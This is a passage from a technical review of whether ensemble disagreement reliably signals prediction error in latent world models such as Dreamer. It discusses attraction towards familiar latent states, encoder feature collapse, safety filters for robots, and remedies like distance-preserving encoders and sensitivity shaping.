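Berger and colleagues tested disagreement on four simulated tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, which were swinging up a pole on a cart and making a cheetah run, a one-legged robot hop and a two-legged walker run. They trained Dreamer agents for one million steps per task with five random seeds, and ran the full experiment with both Gaussian and categorical latent states. They measured uncertainty as the disagreement among five separate networks trained to predict the next latent state. Which formula they used to calculate disagreement made little difference.

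Each test rollout lasted 50 steps. The encoder received images for the first three, and the transition model ran alone for the remaining 47, about three times as long as the rollouts DreamerV3 learns from. The physical error was the average absolute difference between the body positions the added decoder read from the latent states and the simulator's true positions, excluding distance travelled.

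Physical error grew steadily through the imagined rollouts, from both familiar and unfamiliar starts. Disagreement began high in rollouts from unfamiliar starts but soon fell to about the level of the familiar rollouts, although the physical error remained larger. After the first steps, an agent could no longer reliably use disagreement to tell which kind of start a rollout had come from.

Berger and colleagues also compared the predicted rewards with the simulator's rewards for the same actions, using 1,000 rollouts per seed. The predictions were accurate when the encoder received an image at every step, but systematically too high in imagined rollouts. Dreamer trains its policy on such predictions, so it may learn to prefer behaviour that works only in the model. A penalty on disagreement, like LOMPO's, would do little to prevent this in the later steps, where the error is large and the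 disagreement low.

### Attraction towards familiar latent states

Berger and colleagues propose that the transition model pulls rollouts towards regions of latent space that the training data cover well. They call this an attractor. A rollout that starts from a strange posture soon reaches latent states typical of normal running, whether or not the simulated body has recovered. The predictors agree there because they have trained on many such states. If those states also belong to successful behaviour, the reward head predicts high rewards.

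Suppose one latent coordinate is 10 for a walker that has fallen and near 0 for upright walkers, which make up most of the recordings. The real walker stays down under the given actions, so the correct value remains 10. The transition model, however, has learned to multiply the coordinate by 0.8 at each step. It predicts 8 after one step, an error of 2, and about 1.1 after ten steps, an error of 8.9. If disagreement is proportional to the coordinate's distance from 0, by the tenth step it has fallen 89 per cent from its starting value, while the error has more than quadrupled since the first step.

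This model has $L=0.8$, so with a one-step error of 2, the bound on its accumulated error levels off at 10, which equals the distance between the fallen walker and the upright ones. Contraction keeps the error bounded, but here it also removes the evidence that the walker fell.

An RSSM may behave this way for two reasons. Its training objective rewards a prior that matches the encoder's output on recorded images, so the transition model has only learned to produce latent states that belong to recorded situations. Its memory is a gated recurrent unit, a network whose values stay between −1 and 1, so they cannot keep growing during a bad rollout. Berger and colleagues attribute the attraction to the general design of such latent models and leave a formal analysis to later work.

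For contrast, they show an ensemble that predicts the physical state of a similar simulated cheetah. Its predictions from an unfamiliar start became unstable, with large errors and high uncertainty. A wrong velocity leads to a wrong position, which can take the next input further from the training data, where the ensemble members disagree more. This failure is worse in one sense, because the predictions soon become useless, but the agent can detect it from the high uncertainty.

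### How far the evidence supports attraction

The direct evidence for attraction is a set of plots in which Berger and colleagues project the latent states onto two dimensions and draw arrows for the average movement from one step to the next. Rollouts from unfamiliar starts join the main flow of arrows in all the tasks they test this way, with both kinds of latent state. But the Gaussian model's latent state has 230 coordinates, so two states that are close together in a plot may be far apart in the other dimensions. The fall in disagreement is better evidence that the rollouts become familiar, because the predictors use the full latent state.

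That fall may partly result from how the unfamiliar starts were chosen. The conference version of the paper selects them by the disagreement itself, looking for highly uncertain transitions in rollouts that replay recorded actions, because those actions often fit the imagined states badly. If you select the moments when a fluctuating signal is highest, it will usually be lower soon afterwards, even if nothing pulls it down.

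An earlier version of the paper helps answer this objection because it used starts designed by hand: a cheetah tripping over its front leg, a hopper falling through the air and a walker lying on its back. That version had no unfamiliar start for the cart and pole. Disagreement again began high and quickly dropped, and selection can't explain that pattern here. But these postures may also look unfamiliar to the encoder, so the starts don't isolate the transition model.

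Decoding errors can also add to the measured physical error, separately from errors in the rollout. To control for this, Berger and colleagues made a series of one-step predictions, each starting from an image-corrected state, and passed them through the same decoder. From familiar starts, these predictions stayed accurate, so the growing error in the imagined rollouts came from the transition model. From the hand-designed starts, their error rose almost as it did in the imagined rollouts, so the encoder or decoder must have contributed in addition to any accumulated prediction error. In the example rollouts of the conference version, the corrected predictions stay close to the truth from both kinds of start, so encoder or decoder error confounds that comparison less.

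The policy could also produce some of the attraction. In one type of rollout, a trained policy reacts to each imagined state and tries to bring the body back to normal running. The simulator then executes the same actions without adjusting them to the real body's state. When balancing a pole on a cart, for example, the policy can keep the imagined pole upright with constant small corrections, but the same corrections let the real pole fall after a small initial error. The model is still wrong about what those actions do, but the pull towards familiar states comes partly from the policy. A policy trained to maximise predicted reward will also tend to choose actions whose reward the model overestimates, so the high rewards can occur without an attractor.

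*Dreamer-SAC* (2026), which trains a Dreamer-type model for simulated driving, suggests that rare rewards are another source of reward errors. The model's latent and reward errors also grew with rollout length, but it predicted the common near-zero rewards well and had trouble with rare negative ones. A model that misses rare penalties will overestimate reward wherever its rollouts end up.

The ensemble in "Biased Dreams" may also be a weak test of disagreement. Its five networks predict the next deterministic memory, which an RSSM computes without the next image. If the networks receive the full latent state, they are learning to reproduce the output of another network in the model. Their disagreement can show that an input is unfamiliar, but their training target contains no new information about what happened in the environment. Plan2Explore's networks predict features of the next image,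 which do contain that information.

The physical-state ensemble differs from the latent models in several ways, including the simulated task, the network and the input, so the comparison can't show which difference explains the results. The latent models were also all small, with 300-unit layers and 64-by-64-pixel images. The categorical version left out most of the later improvements in DreamerV2 and DreamerV3. It is not known whether a much larger model would show the same attraction.

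### Tests on other latent models

Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, tested a related claim on PreJEPA, a model that predicts image features from a frozen, pretrained encoder. She trained five predictors from different starting weights and measured the rank correlation between their disagreement and their feature-prediction error on the cheetah task. Rank correlation is 1 when all cases fall in the same order on both quantities and 0 when the two orders are unrelated.

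The correlation between disagreement and real error was 0.68 with actions typical of a trained policy, but 0.03 with random actions, which is indistinguishable from no relation. A further test varied the starting situations and the actions separately, and the correlation weakened as either moved away from the training data.

She also looked for attraction. The predicted outcomes of different actions were closer together than the real outcomes, and they moved towards the training data. Both findings fit the account in "Biased Dreams". However, the data did not establish the joint pattern required by her prespecified test for an attractor. PreJEPA isn't an RSSM, so her result neither confirms nor refutes the original claim. She also declines to treat attraction as the cause of her own findings.

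Disagreement tracked error better in two other families of models on the same task. Its rank correlation with error was 0.78 for TD-MPC2, which learns its latent state from rewards and values, and 0.42 for LeWorldModel, which learns from video without rewards. These tests included situations and actions at several distances from the training data, so disagreement does not fail away from that data in every latent model.

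Vakalis tried to improve the disagreement score by mixing it equally with the distance between the predicted state and the training data. The mixture improved the ranking slightly on PreJEPA, where she had developed it, but made it slightly worse on the other two families. Attraction would also be a problem for this approach, because a rollout that drifts back to familiar states gets closer to the training data while its prediction remains wrong.

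*Rollout-Decoded Reconstruction for Long-Horizon Prediction in Latent World Models* (2026) measured the distance between imagined latent states and the encoder's latent states for the real system at the same moment. The distance grew, then levelled off near the average distance between two unrelated states. By then, the rollout retained little information about where the real system was. The rollout could have either settled in a familiar but wrong region or drifted into states unlike any in training. The paper describes its imagined states as off-distribution, which fits the second explanation better.

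### Physical-state ensembles and the size of the error

Disagreement in physical-state ensembles doesn't always signal error as clearly as the cheetah example suggests. In *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, Singh (2026) tested the released version of RWM-U, a world model for a four-legged robot, on ten recorded episodes, but could not establish whether the model had trained on them. RWM-U takes joint and body measurements instead of images and uses disagreement among its five ensemble members as a penalty.

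Over 100 steps, or two seconds of movement, the rank correlation between disagreement and true error was 0.90. Both quantities may grow with time, which alone would produce some correlation, so Singh tested whether disagreement ranked the errors better than the step count did. It did from eight steps onwards.

The members' disagreement was far too small. Over 100 steps, only 4.6 per cent of errors lay within one standard deviation, compared with the 68 per cent expected if the spread matched the errors and the errors were Gaussian. A single correction factor couldn't fix this, because the factor needed grew from 6.6 at one step to 42 over 368 steps.

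Much of the growing gap came from the way the released program runs the ensemble. After each step, it averages the members' predictions and gives that average to all of them as the next input, so differences between their earlier predictions disappear. When Singh let each member continue from its own predictions, the share of errors within one standard deviation rose from 4.6 to 33 per cent, still about half of what it should have been.

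The ensemble in "Biased Dreams" also scores single steps along one shared rollout, so its signal would not add up earlier errors even if the rollout were not attracted to familiar regions. Among the latent designs described earlier, only LOVE differs, because each member imagines its own rollout and the algorithm compares their total returns. Separate rollouts would not fully solve the problem in an RSSM, though. If every member pulls its rollout towards the same familiar region, they will end up agreeing there.

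### Discarding unreliable rollouts

Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*, found disagreement useful for training a policy. They added five small networks like Plan2Explore's to DreamerV3 and used the networks' disagreement both as an exploration reward, added to the task's own reward, and as a filter on which imagined rollouts the policy could learn from.

The filter keeps a running average $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ of the disagreement at each depth $t$ of the rollout. It flags the state at depth $t$ in rollout $n$ if

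$$
u_t^n>\mu_t+2\sigma_t ,
$$

and discards the whole rollout if it has flagged at least a quarter of the states. A short rise in disagreement is thus acceptable, which allows the policy to learn from rollouts that explore the edge of what the model knows. The filter acts after the rollout is complete and doesn't change the predictions.

Liu and colleagues compared the full method with DreamerV3 and several other agents, averaging over five random seeds. The table gives some of their results, with the best competitor's score in the third column.

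| Test | DreamerV3 | Best other agent | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Simulated motorway driving, reward | 375 | 413 | 476 |
| Simulated motorway driving, metres travelled | 391 | 426 | 502 |
| Six control tasks, average score | 456.5 | 542.3 | 607.9 |
| Finger Spin (one of the six) | 401.3 | 846.7 | 756.9 |
| Atari, Up N Down | 11,894 | 16,096 | 20,197 |
| Atari, Gopher | 2,977 | 4,479 | 3,122 |

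Their agent had the best score on four of the six control tasks and four of the five Atari games. It was also better than its competitors at navigating mazes of two sizes. But the authors chose control tasks on which DreamerV3 does much worse from images than from physical state, and Atari games on which it does poorly, so the average gain over DreamerV3 might be smaller on a wider set of tasks. In the driving test, their agent's crash intensity was higher than DreamerV3's (3,064 against 2,449), but its car travelled further, so the intensity per metre was about the same.

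On the driving task, the filter alone improved on DreamerV3, as did the exploration reward alone, and combining them worked best. An ensemble of five members did better than one of three, but seven or ten members did about as well as five. Training the members on different random samples of the recordings made no clear difference.

On all four benchmarks, average disagreement rose with rollout depth. A filter that set one threshold from statistics pooled over all depths performed worse than one that set a threshold for each depth from its own average and standard deviation, presumably because a common threshold flags the later steps of any rollout.

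None of these tests measured whether the discarded rollouts had larger physical errors than the kept ones. They also didn't compare the filter with one that discards the same number of rollouts at random, or one that discards those with the most extreme predicted rewards. The better driving score is good evidence that the filter helps, but only indirect evidence that it does so by finding wrong predictions.

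### Why a poor measure of accumulated error can still help

The filter only needs disagreement to rank rollouts at the same depth, not to measure the size of their physical error, because it compares those rollouts with each other and removes the unusual ones. If errors are ten times larger at step 15 than at step 1, and disagreement only doubles, the filter can still pick out the worst rollouts at step 15. In Singh's results for the four-legged robot, disagreement similarly put the errors in nearly the right order but was far off on their size.

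A relative threshold also fails when all the rollouts go wrong together, because the threshold rises with their average disagreement and the filter keeps most of them. However bad the model is, at most a fifth of the states at any depth can exceed a threshold two standard deviations above the average, as long as the running statistics match the current batch.

The filter also discards a whole 16-step rollout if four of its states are flagged, including later steps where disagreement has returned to normal. It might therefore discard rollouts like those in "Biased Dreams", where disagreement is high at first and low afterwards. This depends on how many steps disagreement stays high, and neither group tested the filter on such rollouts. A safety filter that checks only the disagreement of a state 30 steps ahead would miss high disagreement earlier in the rollout.

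The two papers may differ on whether disagreement rises or falls with depth partly because their rollouts start in different places. DreamerV3 starts its rollouts from recorded situations, where disagreement is low and can rise. The falling curves in "Biased Dreams" come from rollouts that started where disagreement was unusually high. Liu and colleagues also reward their policy for reaching states where the predictors disagree, so their rollouts should tend to move towards such states. Their networks predict image features instead of the model's own memory, which may also contribute to the difference.

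The abstract of the conference version of "Biased Dreams" is compatible with this. Berger and colleagues accept that disagreement captures local epistemic uncertainty, and limit their criticism to the error that accumulates over long rollouts. Policy training can tolerate such a signal. If the filter wrongly discards a good rollout, the model can imagine another with little computation, and if it misses a bad one, that rollout is one of a great many. A robot about to act on a single long prediction has no such margin for error.

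### Information that disappears without disagreement

Even at a single step, the predictors may agree on an error that matters for the task. In *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap*, Kwon, Delavari and colleagues (2026) trained an RSSM on 96,000 frames of expert driving in a simulator, with five transition heads to measure disagreement. They then trained a small network to detect from the latent state whether an obstacle was ahead, and applied it to both image-corrected and imagined states.

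AUROC here is the probability that a signal scores a random scene with an obstacle above a random scene without one, so 0.5 is chance. The small network reached 0.85 on image-corrected latent states, 0.79 after one imagined step and 0.71 after 15, because the transition model gradually lost the obstacle. The disagreement of the five heads had an AUROC of 0.52 after one step and 0.51 after 15, so it did not identify the scenes that needed more caution. Without obstacle coordinates from the simulator, the planner attempted a route with three obstacles three times and avoided none of the obstacles.

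Kwon and colleagues conclude that the heads agree on how obstacles are forgotten, but their evidence comes from only one trained model. The small network was also trained only on image-corrected states, so it may recover the obstacle less accurately from imagined states even when they still represent it. Part of the apparent loss would then be measurement error, although a constant mismatch would not explain why the score kept falling with each further step.

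Also, the AUROC of 0.52 measures only how well disagreement separates scenes with an obstacle from scenes without one. This is narrower than measuring whether disagreement tracks error, since the model may have made other errors in both kinds of scene. A more direct test would use only scenes with an obstacle and check whether disagreement was higher in the rollouts that lost it.

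## What does disagreement show when the encoder is wrong?

Latent disagreement has two inputs, the latent state and the action, so camera images can affect it only by changing the latent state. If the encoder maps two different histories of images and actions to the same latent state, disagreement is identical for both, whatever the images showed. Write $e(H)$ for the latent state that the encoder and memory produce from a history $H$, and $D$ for disagreement. Then

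$$
e(H_1)=e(H_2)\quad\Rightarrow\quad D\big(e(H_1),a\big)=D\big(e(H_2),a\big)\ \text{ for every action } a .
$$

Neither a larger ensemble nor a better formula for the spread changes this, because both operate on the encoder's output. The argument applies directly to Plan2Explore, LOMPO and UNISafe. LOVE's members share only part of the encoder, but if that part gives two images the same features, none of the five members can distinguish the images.

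The encoder probably rarely maps a strange image to exactly the same latent state as a familiar one, but a near match has almost the same effect on disagreement. If moving the latent state by a distance $\delta$ changes disagreement by at most $K\delta$, a small shift from the familiar image's latent state can raise disagreement only slightly.

Mapping two histories to one latent state is sometimes correct. A tower should get nearly the same latent state in bright and dim light, since the lighting doesn't change how it will behave. Giving a tower with a missing block the same latent state as a complete tower is a mistake, but disagreement can be just as low in this case, so we can't use disagreement alone to tell the two cases apart.

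### One new colour, three encoders

Suppose a camera watches an object at position $x$, between 0 and 1, with colour $c$. In every training recording the colour is 0. The encoder outputs a single number,

$$
z = x + wc ,
$$

where $w$ is one of its weights. Because $c$ is always 0 in training, the product $wc$ is 0 too, and the training loss doesn't depend on $w$. Training gives no reason to prefer one value over another, so $w$ stays wherever it started (unless the training method also shrinks unused weights).

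The object doesn't move, so two predictors learn that the next latent state equals the current one. They agree for latent states between 0 and 1. Above 1 they have no data, and one continues with slope 0.9 and the other with slope 1.1. Now an object with the new colour, $c=1$, appears at $x=0.2$.

| Weight $w$ | Latent state | The two predictions | Disagreement | Error in encoded position |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
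| 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 and 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 3.2 | 2.98 and 3.42 | 0.44 | 3 |

With $w=0$, the encoder ignores the colour and the latent state is correct, so low disagreement is appropriate. With $w=0.3$, the encoder places the object at 0.5. Both predictors have trained on many objects at 0.5, so they agree, but both are wrong by almost a third of the available space. With $w=3$, the latent state lands far outside the training range and the predictors disagree.

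All three encoders have identical training loss. They would also score the same on held-out recordings containing only the old colour, so ordinary validation can't distinguish them. Any $w$ between −0.2 and 0.8 keeps this object's latent state inside the familiar range, but only $w=0$ is correct.

Disagreement also depends on the object's position. With $w=0.3$ and the object at 0.9, the latent state is 1.2 and the predictions are 1.18 and 1.22, so the predictors disagree slightly, although the encoder's error is the same 0.3 as before. Even the clear signal at $w=3$ depends on the two predictors extrapolating differently. If both had a slope of 0.9 above 1, they would agree on 2.98.

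High disagreement doesn't prove that the encoder has lost information, either. Suppose the encoder outputs $x$ and $3c$, and gives 0.2 and 3 for the new object. The position is correct, but no recording contains a 3 in the second coordinate, so the predictors may well disagree. A policy that used only the first coordinate would be unaffected.

### Why encoders merge new images with familiar ones

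Researchers call the harmful version of this merging feature collapse. Jimenez (2023), in *Vecchia Gaussian Process Ensembles on Internal Representations of Deep Neural Networks*, describes it as distinct inputs mapping to identical feature vectors. Much of the work on it concerns image classifiers. A network trained to tell cats from lorries needs to keep only the information that separates the two. It may then give a fox the same features as a cat, and an uncertainty score computed from those features will be as low for the fox as for the cat.

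A world model with a decoder has to keep more information than a classifier does, because it must reconstruct the whole image. But it only has to keep differences that occur in the training images. If every block in the recordings is bare wood, the decoder can learn to draw wood without receiving any information about colour. Even obvious differences can be lost this way. Hansen and Wang's model redrew a maze that looked plainly different from its training images, using walls from its training data.

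The KL term also encourages this somewhat, because it favors latent states that are easy to forecast. Models trained without reconstruction, such as MuDreamer, have an even weaker training signal to keep details that don't help with their other predictions.

Reconstruction can also cause the opposite problem. *DMC-VB* (2024), a benchmark for learning control from images with visual distractions, criticises reconstruction-based models for failing to discard distractions and for generalising poorly when the images change. If the encoder keeps an irrelevant background, a change in that background may move the latent state a long way. This is closer to the case $w=3$, where disagreement may rise.

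The memory, which an RSSM's encoder combines with each image, is another reason why a strange image may have little effect. Suppose the memory implies that a block is at 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the image on its own would suggest 0.9, with a standard deviation of 0.3. Bayes' rule for two Gaussians gives the image a weight of

$$
\frac{0.1^2}{0.1^2+0.3^2}=0.1 ,
$$

so the combined estimate is 0.54. An RSSM doesn't apply this formula explicitly, but its training objective is highest when the posterior matches the Bayesian answer for the recorded data. On familiar data the weighting is useful, because it filters out noise in single images. If somebody has just moved the block, the same weighting keeps the latent state close to where the block used to be.

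An ensemble can receive a mostly familiar input at the moment the camera view changes, because a new image at first affects only the random part of the latent state. In Seo and colleagues' simulated car, the latent state has 512 numbers from the memory and 32 from the random part. When an odd image first appears, 94 per cent of the numbers that the ensemble receives are the same as they would have been with an ordinary image. In the block tasks the share is a third, because the random part has 1,024 numbers. These shares don't measure influence, since a network can give a few inputs a great deal of weight, and the image also affects the memory from the next step onwards.

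### Recoloured blocks in the Jenga test

Seo and colleagues tested their safety filter on Jenga scenes that looked different from the training recordings. The filter normally replaces an unsafe action with one from its own fallback policy. For these tests, they added a rule that halts the robot so that a person can take over if even the fallback action has disagreement above the threshold.

In one scene the target block had a new colour. An operator tried to grasp it and then pushed it to the right, which endangered the tower. Disagreement for the fallback action stayed below the threshold, and the filter suppressed the push, as it would have with an ordinary block. In other scenes, where the researchers changed the view much more heavily, the filter could not find an action with low disagreement, and the robot halted.

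Both results are desirable and match the first and last rows of the colour example. The encoder seems to have mapped the recoloured block to a usable latent state and the heavily altered scenes to unfamiliar ones. However, the test is qualitative, consisting of a few illustrated scenes with no count of how often the robot halted correctly, halted needlessly or failed to halt.

Seo and colleagues describe the latent model as still reliable with the recoloured block, citing disagreement below the threshold. That reasoning is circular on its own, because an encoder with $w=0.3$ would also produce low disagreement. The filter also stopped a dangerous push, which is better evidence because it would have been less likely if the encoder had misplaced the block.

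The dangerous case is an image that has changed enough to mislead the encoder but not enough to produce an unfamiliar latent state. One could look for such cases by altering a scene in small steps and independently measuring the true block positions at each step. Seo and colleagues call for further work on detecting such failures and warn that the filter may act randomly or overconfidently after an unfamiliar image.

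### Visual distractions in V-D4RL

An older benchmark, V-D4RL, measures how much an agent's performance can drop when the images change. *Challenges and Opportunities in Offline Reinforcement Learning from Visual Observations* (Lu, Ball and colleagues, 2022) introduced it as a collection of recorded control tasks for offline learning from images. One of the paper's agents, Offline DV2, is a version of DreamerV2 with seven transition heads. It subtracts the heads' disagreement from the imagined reward, much as LOMPO does.

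The agent trained on 100,000 steps of a simulated walker taking random actions and was then tested with three strengths of visual distraction. Each score is an average over six random seeds, on a scale from 0 to 100. The two distraction columns use separate sets of distractions, neither of which this agent saw in training.

| Strength of distraction | Ordinary images | Distraction set A | Distraction set B |
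|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Low | 28.7 | 25.9 | 20.0 |
| Moderate | 28.7 | 21.0 | 15.1 |
| High | 28.7 | 14.1 | 10.7 |

The walker's body and the physics were the same throughout, so the loss of up to 63 per cent comes from how the agent processed the images. The scores are noisy, with a standard deviation of 13.0 across seeds on ordinary images, but they fall as strength increases in both columns.

Lu and colleagues call this surprisingly good generalisation, which seems to conflict with the criticism in *DMC-VB*. Much of the difference comes from their comparison with an agent that had no world model. That agent, trained on recordings of a running cheetah, fell from 79.1 to about 1 under low distraction, so keeping 70 per cent of a score is good by comparison. But the two agents had different tasks and datasets, so the comparison can't show that the world model was the reason. *DMC-VB* also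 notes that V-D4RL covers only a small fraction of the possible combinations of body, behaviour and distraction.

Training on distracted images was of limited help. Replacing a quarter or more of the recordings with strongly distracted ones from set A lowered the score on set B from 10.7 to between 5.2 and 6.4. An agent trained only on strongly distracted images scored 25.4 on those distractions and 3.2 on ordinary images. In the colour example, adding one more colour to the recordings constrains the encoder's response to that colour but not to a third.

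Lu and colleagues also changed the length of the walker's legs, which alters both the physics and the image. They trained on four leg lengths and tested on four others. The agent scored 24.4 on the training lengths, 25.3 on lengths between them and 24.9 on lengths outside their range. A new background or camera view was therefore a bigger problem for this agent than a small change in leg length. However, all these scores are low, and a policy with so little skill may not depend much on exact leg length.

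The reported scores measure how much the changed images hurt performance, but they don't show whether disagreement would have given a warning. Offline DV2 uses disagreement as a penalty only while it trains its policy in imagination. The agent doesn't compute it once the policy is running, so the penalty could not react to the distractions.

The benchmark's distractions exist only in the images, so a researcher can test this directly by rendering the same walk with and without them and running both versions through the encoder. The distance between the two latent states would measure how far the distraction moved the encoder's output, and the disagreement on the distracted version would show whether the signal had responded. The worrying cases would be those where the latent state is wrong but the disagreement is ordinary. In Offline DV2 the signal would also come late, because the seven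 heads take only the memory as input and the memory at each step doesn't yet include that step's image.

### Lighting and camera changes in a robot policy

Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, made controlled changes to camera images and measured several uncertainty scores directly. They studied SmolVLA, a network that turns images, a written instruction and the robot's joint state into actions. SmolVLA isn't a world model and has no transition model whose predictions could disagree, but the results are still relevant because the scores depend on learned features, as latent disagreement does.

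One kind of score measures how far an observation lies from the training demonstrations in the policy's features. It is close to 0 near a demonstration and close to 1 far from all of them. The researchers computed this score at different depths of the network and compared it with the disagreement between two separately trained policies, using ten simulated household tasks and three random seeds. The table gives each score's AUROC for distinguishing altered starting observations from unaltered ones of the same task.

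| Change to the starting images | Early features, better camera | Late features, near the action output | Disagreement of two policies |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Wrist image blacked out | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Light at 40 per cent | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| External camera moved 4 cm and 6° | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| New table texture | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Mild noise on both images | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
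| Target three-quarters hidden in the external image | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.60 |

Most changes were easier to detect in the early features than in the late ones, as one would expect if the network gradually discards detail. The comparison favours the early features, however, because their column gives the score from whichever camera did better, while the other two scores also depend on inputs that had not changed. The contrast was starker when the robot reported its hand 3 centimetres from its true position. A score on the raw joint state detected this every time, while one of the scores that combine all the late features stayed at chance. Keller and colleagues warn that feature collapse, averaging and compression can each hide a relevant difference.

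Early features can miss a new combination of familiar inputs. When the robot received the instruction for a different task, whose objects were missing from the scene, every score based on early features stayed at chance, because the images and the instruction were each familiar. The late features and the two-policy disagreement detected the mismatch well, with AUROCs between 0.93 and 1.00. A check on image features alone would probably also miss the old camera images in the tomato experiment, since each one looked ordinary.

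How easily a score detected a change was only roughly related to how much success the policy lost, with rank correlations between 0.75 and 0.79 across the changes. Blacking out the wrist camera reduced success to zero. Mild noise caused no measurable loss, even though it was fairly easy to detect from the early wrist features.

### Encoders that preserve distances

If the trouble is that the encoder puts different images in the same place, an obvious remedy is to forbid it. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) recommends a bi-Lipschitz constraint, which bounds how much the feature extractor $f$ may shrink or stretch the distance between any two inputs:

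$$
k_1\,\|o-o'\|\;\le\;\|f(o)-f(o')\|\;\le\;k_2\,\|o-o'\| .
$$

The lower bound prevents collapse by forcing different inputs to have different features. The upper bound keeps the features smooth, so the network can still generalise from one image to similar ones.

There are two common ways to approximate this. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (2020) introduces DUQ, a classifier that learns a central point for each class and uses the distance to the nearest one as its uncertainty. DUQ penalises gradients during training so that distances between features stay meaningful, according to *probly* (2026), a paper on software for uncertainty-aware machine learning. Another classifier, DDU, combines spectral normalisation, which limits how far a layer's weights can stretch any vector, with residual connections, which add a layer's input back to its output.

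The combination works because a residual block computes $x+g(x)$. If $g$ multiplies distances by at most $c$, with $c$ below 1, the block multiplies them by a factor between $1-c$ and $1+c$, so it can't map two different inputs to the same output. The guarantee weakens quickly with depth. For ten blocks with $c=0.5$, the lower bound on the combined factor is $0.5^{10}$, or about 0.001. Real networks may shrink distances much less than this, but the bound alone doesn't rule out near-collapse.

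A more basic obstacle for a world model is that no continuous encoder can compress images into far fewer dimensions and still give every image a different latent state. The encoder for Seo and colleagues' simulated car reduces images of 128 by 128 pixels in three colours, or 49,152 numbers, to a latent state of 544 numbers. The constraint could hold at most for a restricted set of images, such as the views a particular camera can produce, and the researcher would have to choose that set before knowing what the robot will encounter.

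It also matters which distance the encoder preserves. An encoder that preserved pixel distances would move the latent state a great deal when the lights dim, because the image changes so much, and hardly at all when one thin block slides a centimetre out of a tower. In the colour example, preserving distances means giving colour its own coordinate, as in the encoder with outputs $x$ and $3c$. That removes the silent error, but any new colour may then raise an alarm, even when colour makes no difference.

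The evidence for these methods so far comes mainly from classification. DUE, the method in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning*, distinguished CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles) from SVHN (photographs of house numbers) better than other single-pass methods did. Detecting one misplaced object in a familiar room is much harder.

Jimenez's method needs no retraining, so it works with networks that somebody else has already trained. It fits Gaussian processes to the outputs of several hidden layers. Gaussian processes predict from similar training examples and become less certain when none are nearby. A difference that has vanished by the last layer may still be visible in an earlier one. Applying the method to a world model would mean computing the score inside the encoder instead of after it. Keller and colleagues' results with early features offer some support for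 this idea, but they also give reason for caution about unfamiliar combinations.

### Several encoders, or one with wider training

An ensemble can also include the encoder. In the colour example, suppose two encoders start with different random weights, $w=0.3$ and $w=-0.1$. They place the new object at 0.5 and 0.1. Each latent state is familiar, so disagreement within either model is zero, but the two models' positions differ by 0.4. If the weights come from a Gaussian centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.3, the average error of one encoder is 0.24 and the average gap between two is 0.34. In this idealised case, the gap is a reasonable guide to the size of the error.

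The comparison needs a quantity that means the same thing in both models, such as position in this example. In practice it could be predicted reward, probability of failure or the decoded image.

Separate encoders help only if their errors differ. If the architecture or the data push every $w$ towards 0.3, all the encoders will place the object at 0.5. Training several complete world models also takes a lot of compute. In Keller and colleagues' tests, the closest comparison available here, the disagreement of two whole policies had an average AUROC of 0.80 across 17 changes to images, instructions and robot state. The two distance scores that combined all of a single policy's inputs reached 0.81 and 0.86, and the faster one took up to about 50 times less time to compute.

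A pretrained encoder addresses the cause more directly. It has trained on millions of varied photographs, which show objects in many colours and under many lights, so its equivalent of $w$ is no longer arbitrary. This makes it more likely to represent a new colour as a new colour. The predictors still train only on the robot's own recordings, so they may disagree about the unfamiliar colour or extrapolate in the same wrong way. Vakalis's results on PreJEPA show that disagreement can lose its relation to error even with a pretrained, frozen encoder.

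Encoders can also be pretrained to ignore distractions. *DMC-VB* cites evidence that inverse dynamics pretraining, in which a network learns to infer an action from the images before and after it, helps agents that learn offline from images with distractions. The resulting features keep whatever the robot's actions affect and can leave out background details such as wallpaper. This pushes the encoder towards $w=0$ for irrelevant details, which should reduce errors and needless alarms. However, if a detail that never mattered in training later becomes important, the encoder may not register it at all.

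### Sensitivity shaping

A transition model can merge actions much as an encoder merges images. *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found this in a Dreamer model trained only on collision-free drives of a simulated car. Near the obstacle, the recordings contained many positions but few different steering commands, because most commands there would have led to a crash. The model learned to predict nearly the same next latent state whatever the steering, so its prediction for an untried, dangerous command looked like an ordinary safe drive.

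Yu and colleagues gradually moved the command away from the recorded one and tracked three uncertainty scores. The distance to the nearest recorded transitions stayed below the alarm threshold throughout. Ensemble disagreement rose on average, but in individual situations it sometimes fell as the command became more unusual, which they attribute to ensemble members sharing the same weak response to steering. A score based on flow matching, which learns the distribution of recorded transitions, responded best but still failed to flag some dangerous commands.

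They also prove when such an error must go unnoticed. Let $d$ be the distance between a new command and a recorded one. Suppose the true next latent state, as the encoder would output it, moves by at least $md$, while the predicted one moves by at most $L_Fd$, with $L_F$ smaller than $m$. The error at the recorded command is $\varepsilon_0$, the score there lies $\gamma$ below the threshold, and the score rises by at most $K$ for each unit that the prediction moves. Then the error exceeds $E$ and the score still accepts the command whenever

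$$
\frac{E+\varepsilon_0}{m-L_F}\;<\;d\;\le\;\frac{\gamma}{K L_F},
$$

provided $d$ is small enough for the assumptions to hold. With $m=2$, $L_F=0.5$, $\varepsilon_0=0.1$, $\gamma=0.3$ and $K=1$, every command between 0.4 and 0.6 away from the recorded one has an error above 0.5 and causes no alarm. This form of the result covers scores that depend only on the predicted next state. Ensemble disagreement also takes the action as input, so for disagreement the argument is less direct.

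Their remedy, sensitivity shaping, adds a term to the training loss that penalises the model when its prediction responds too weakly to small changes in the action:

$$
\mathcal L_{\text{reg}}=\mathbb E\Big[\max\Big(0,\;g-\Big\|\frac{\partial F(z,a)}{\partial a}\Big\|_F^2\Big)\Big].
$$

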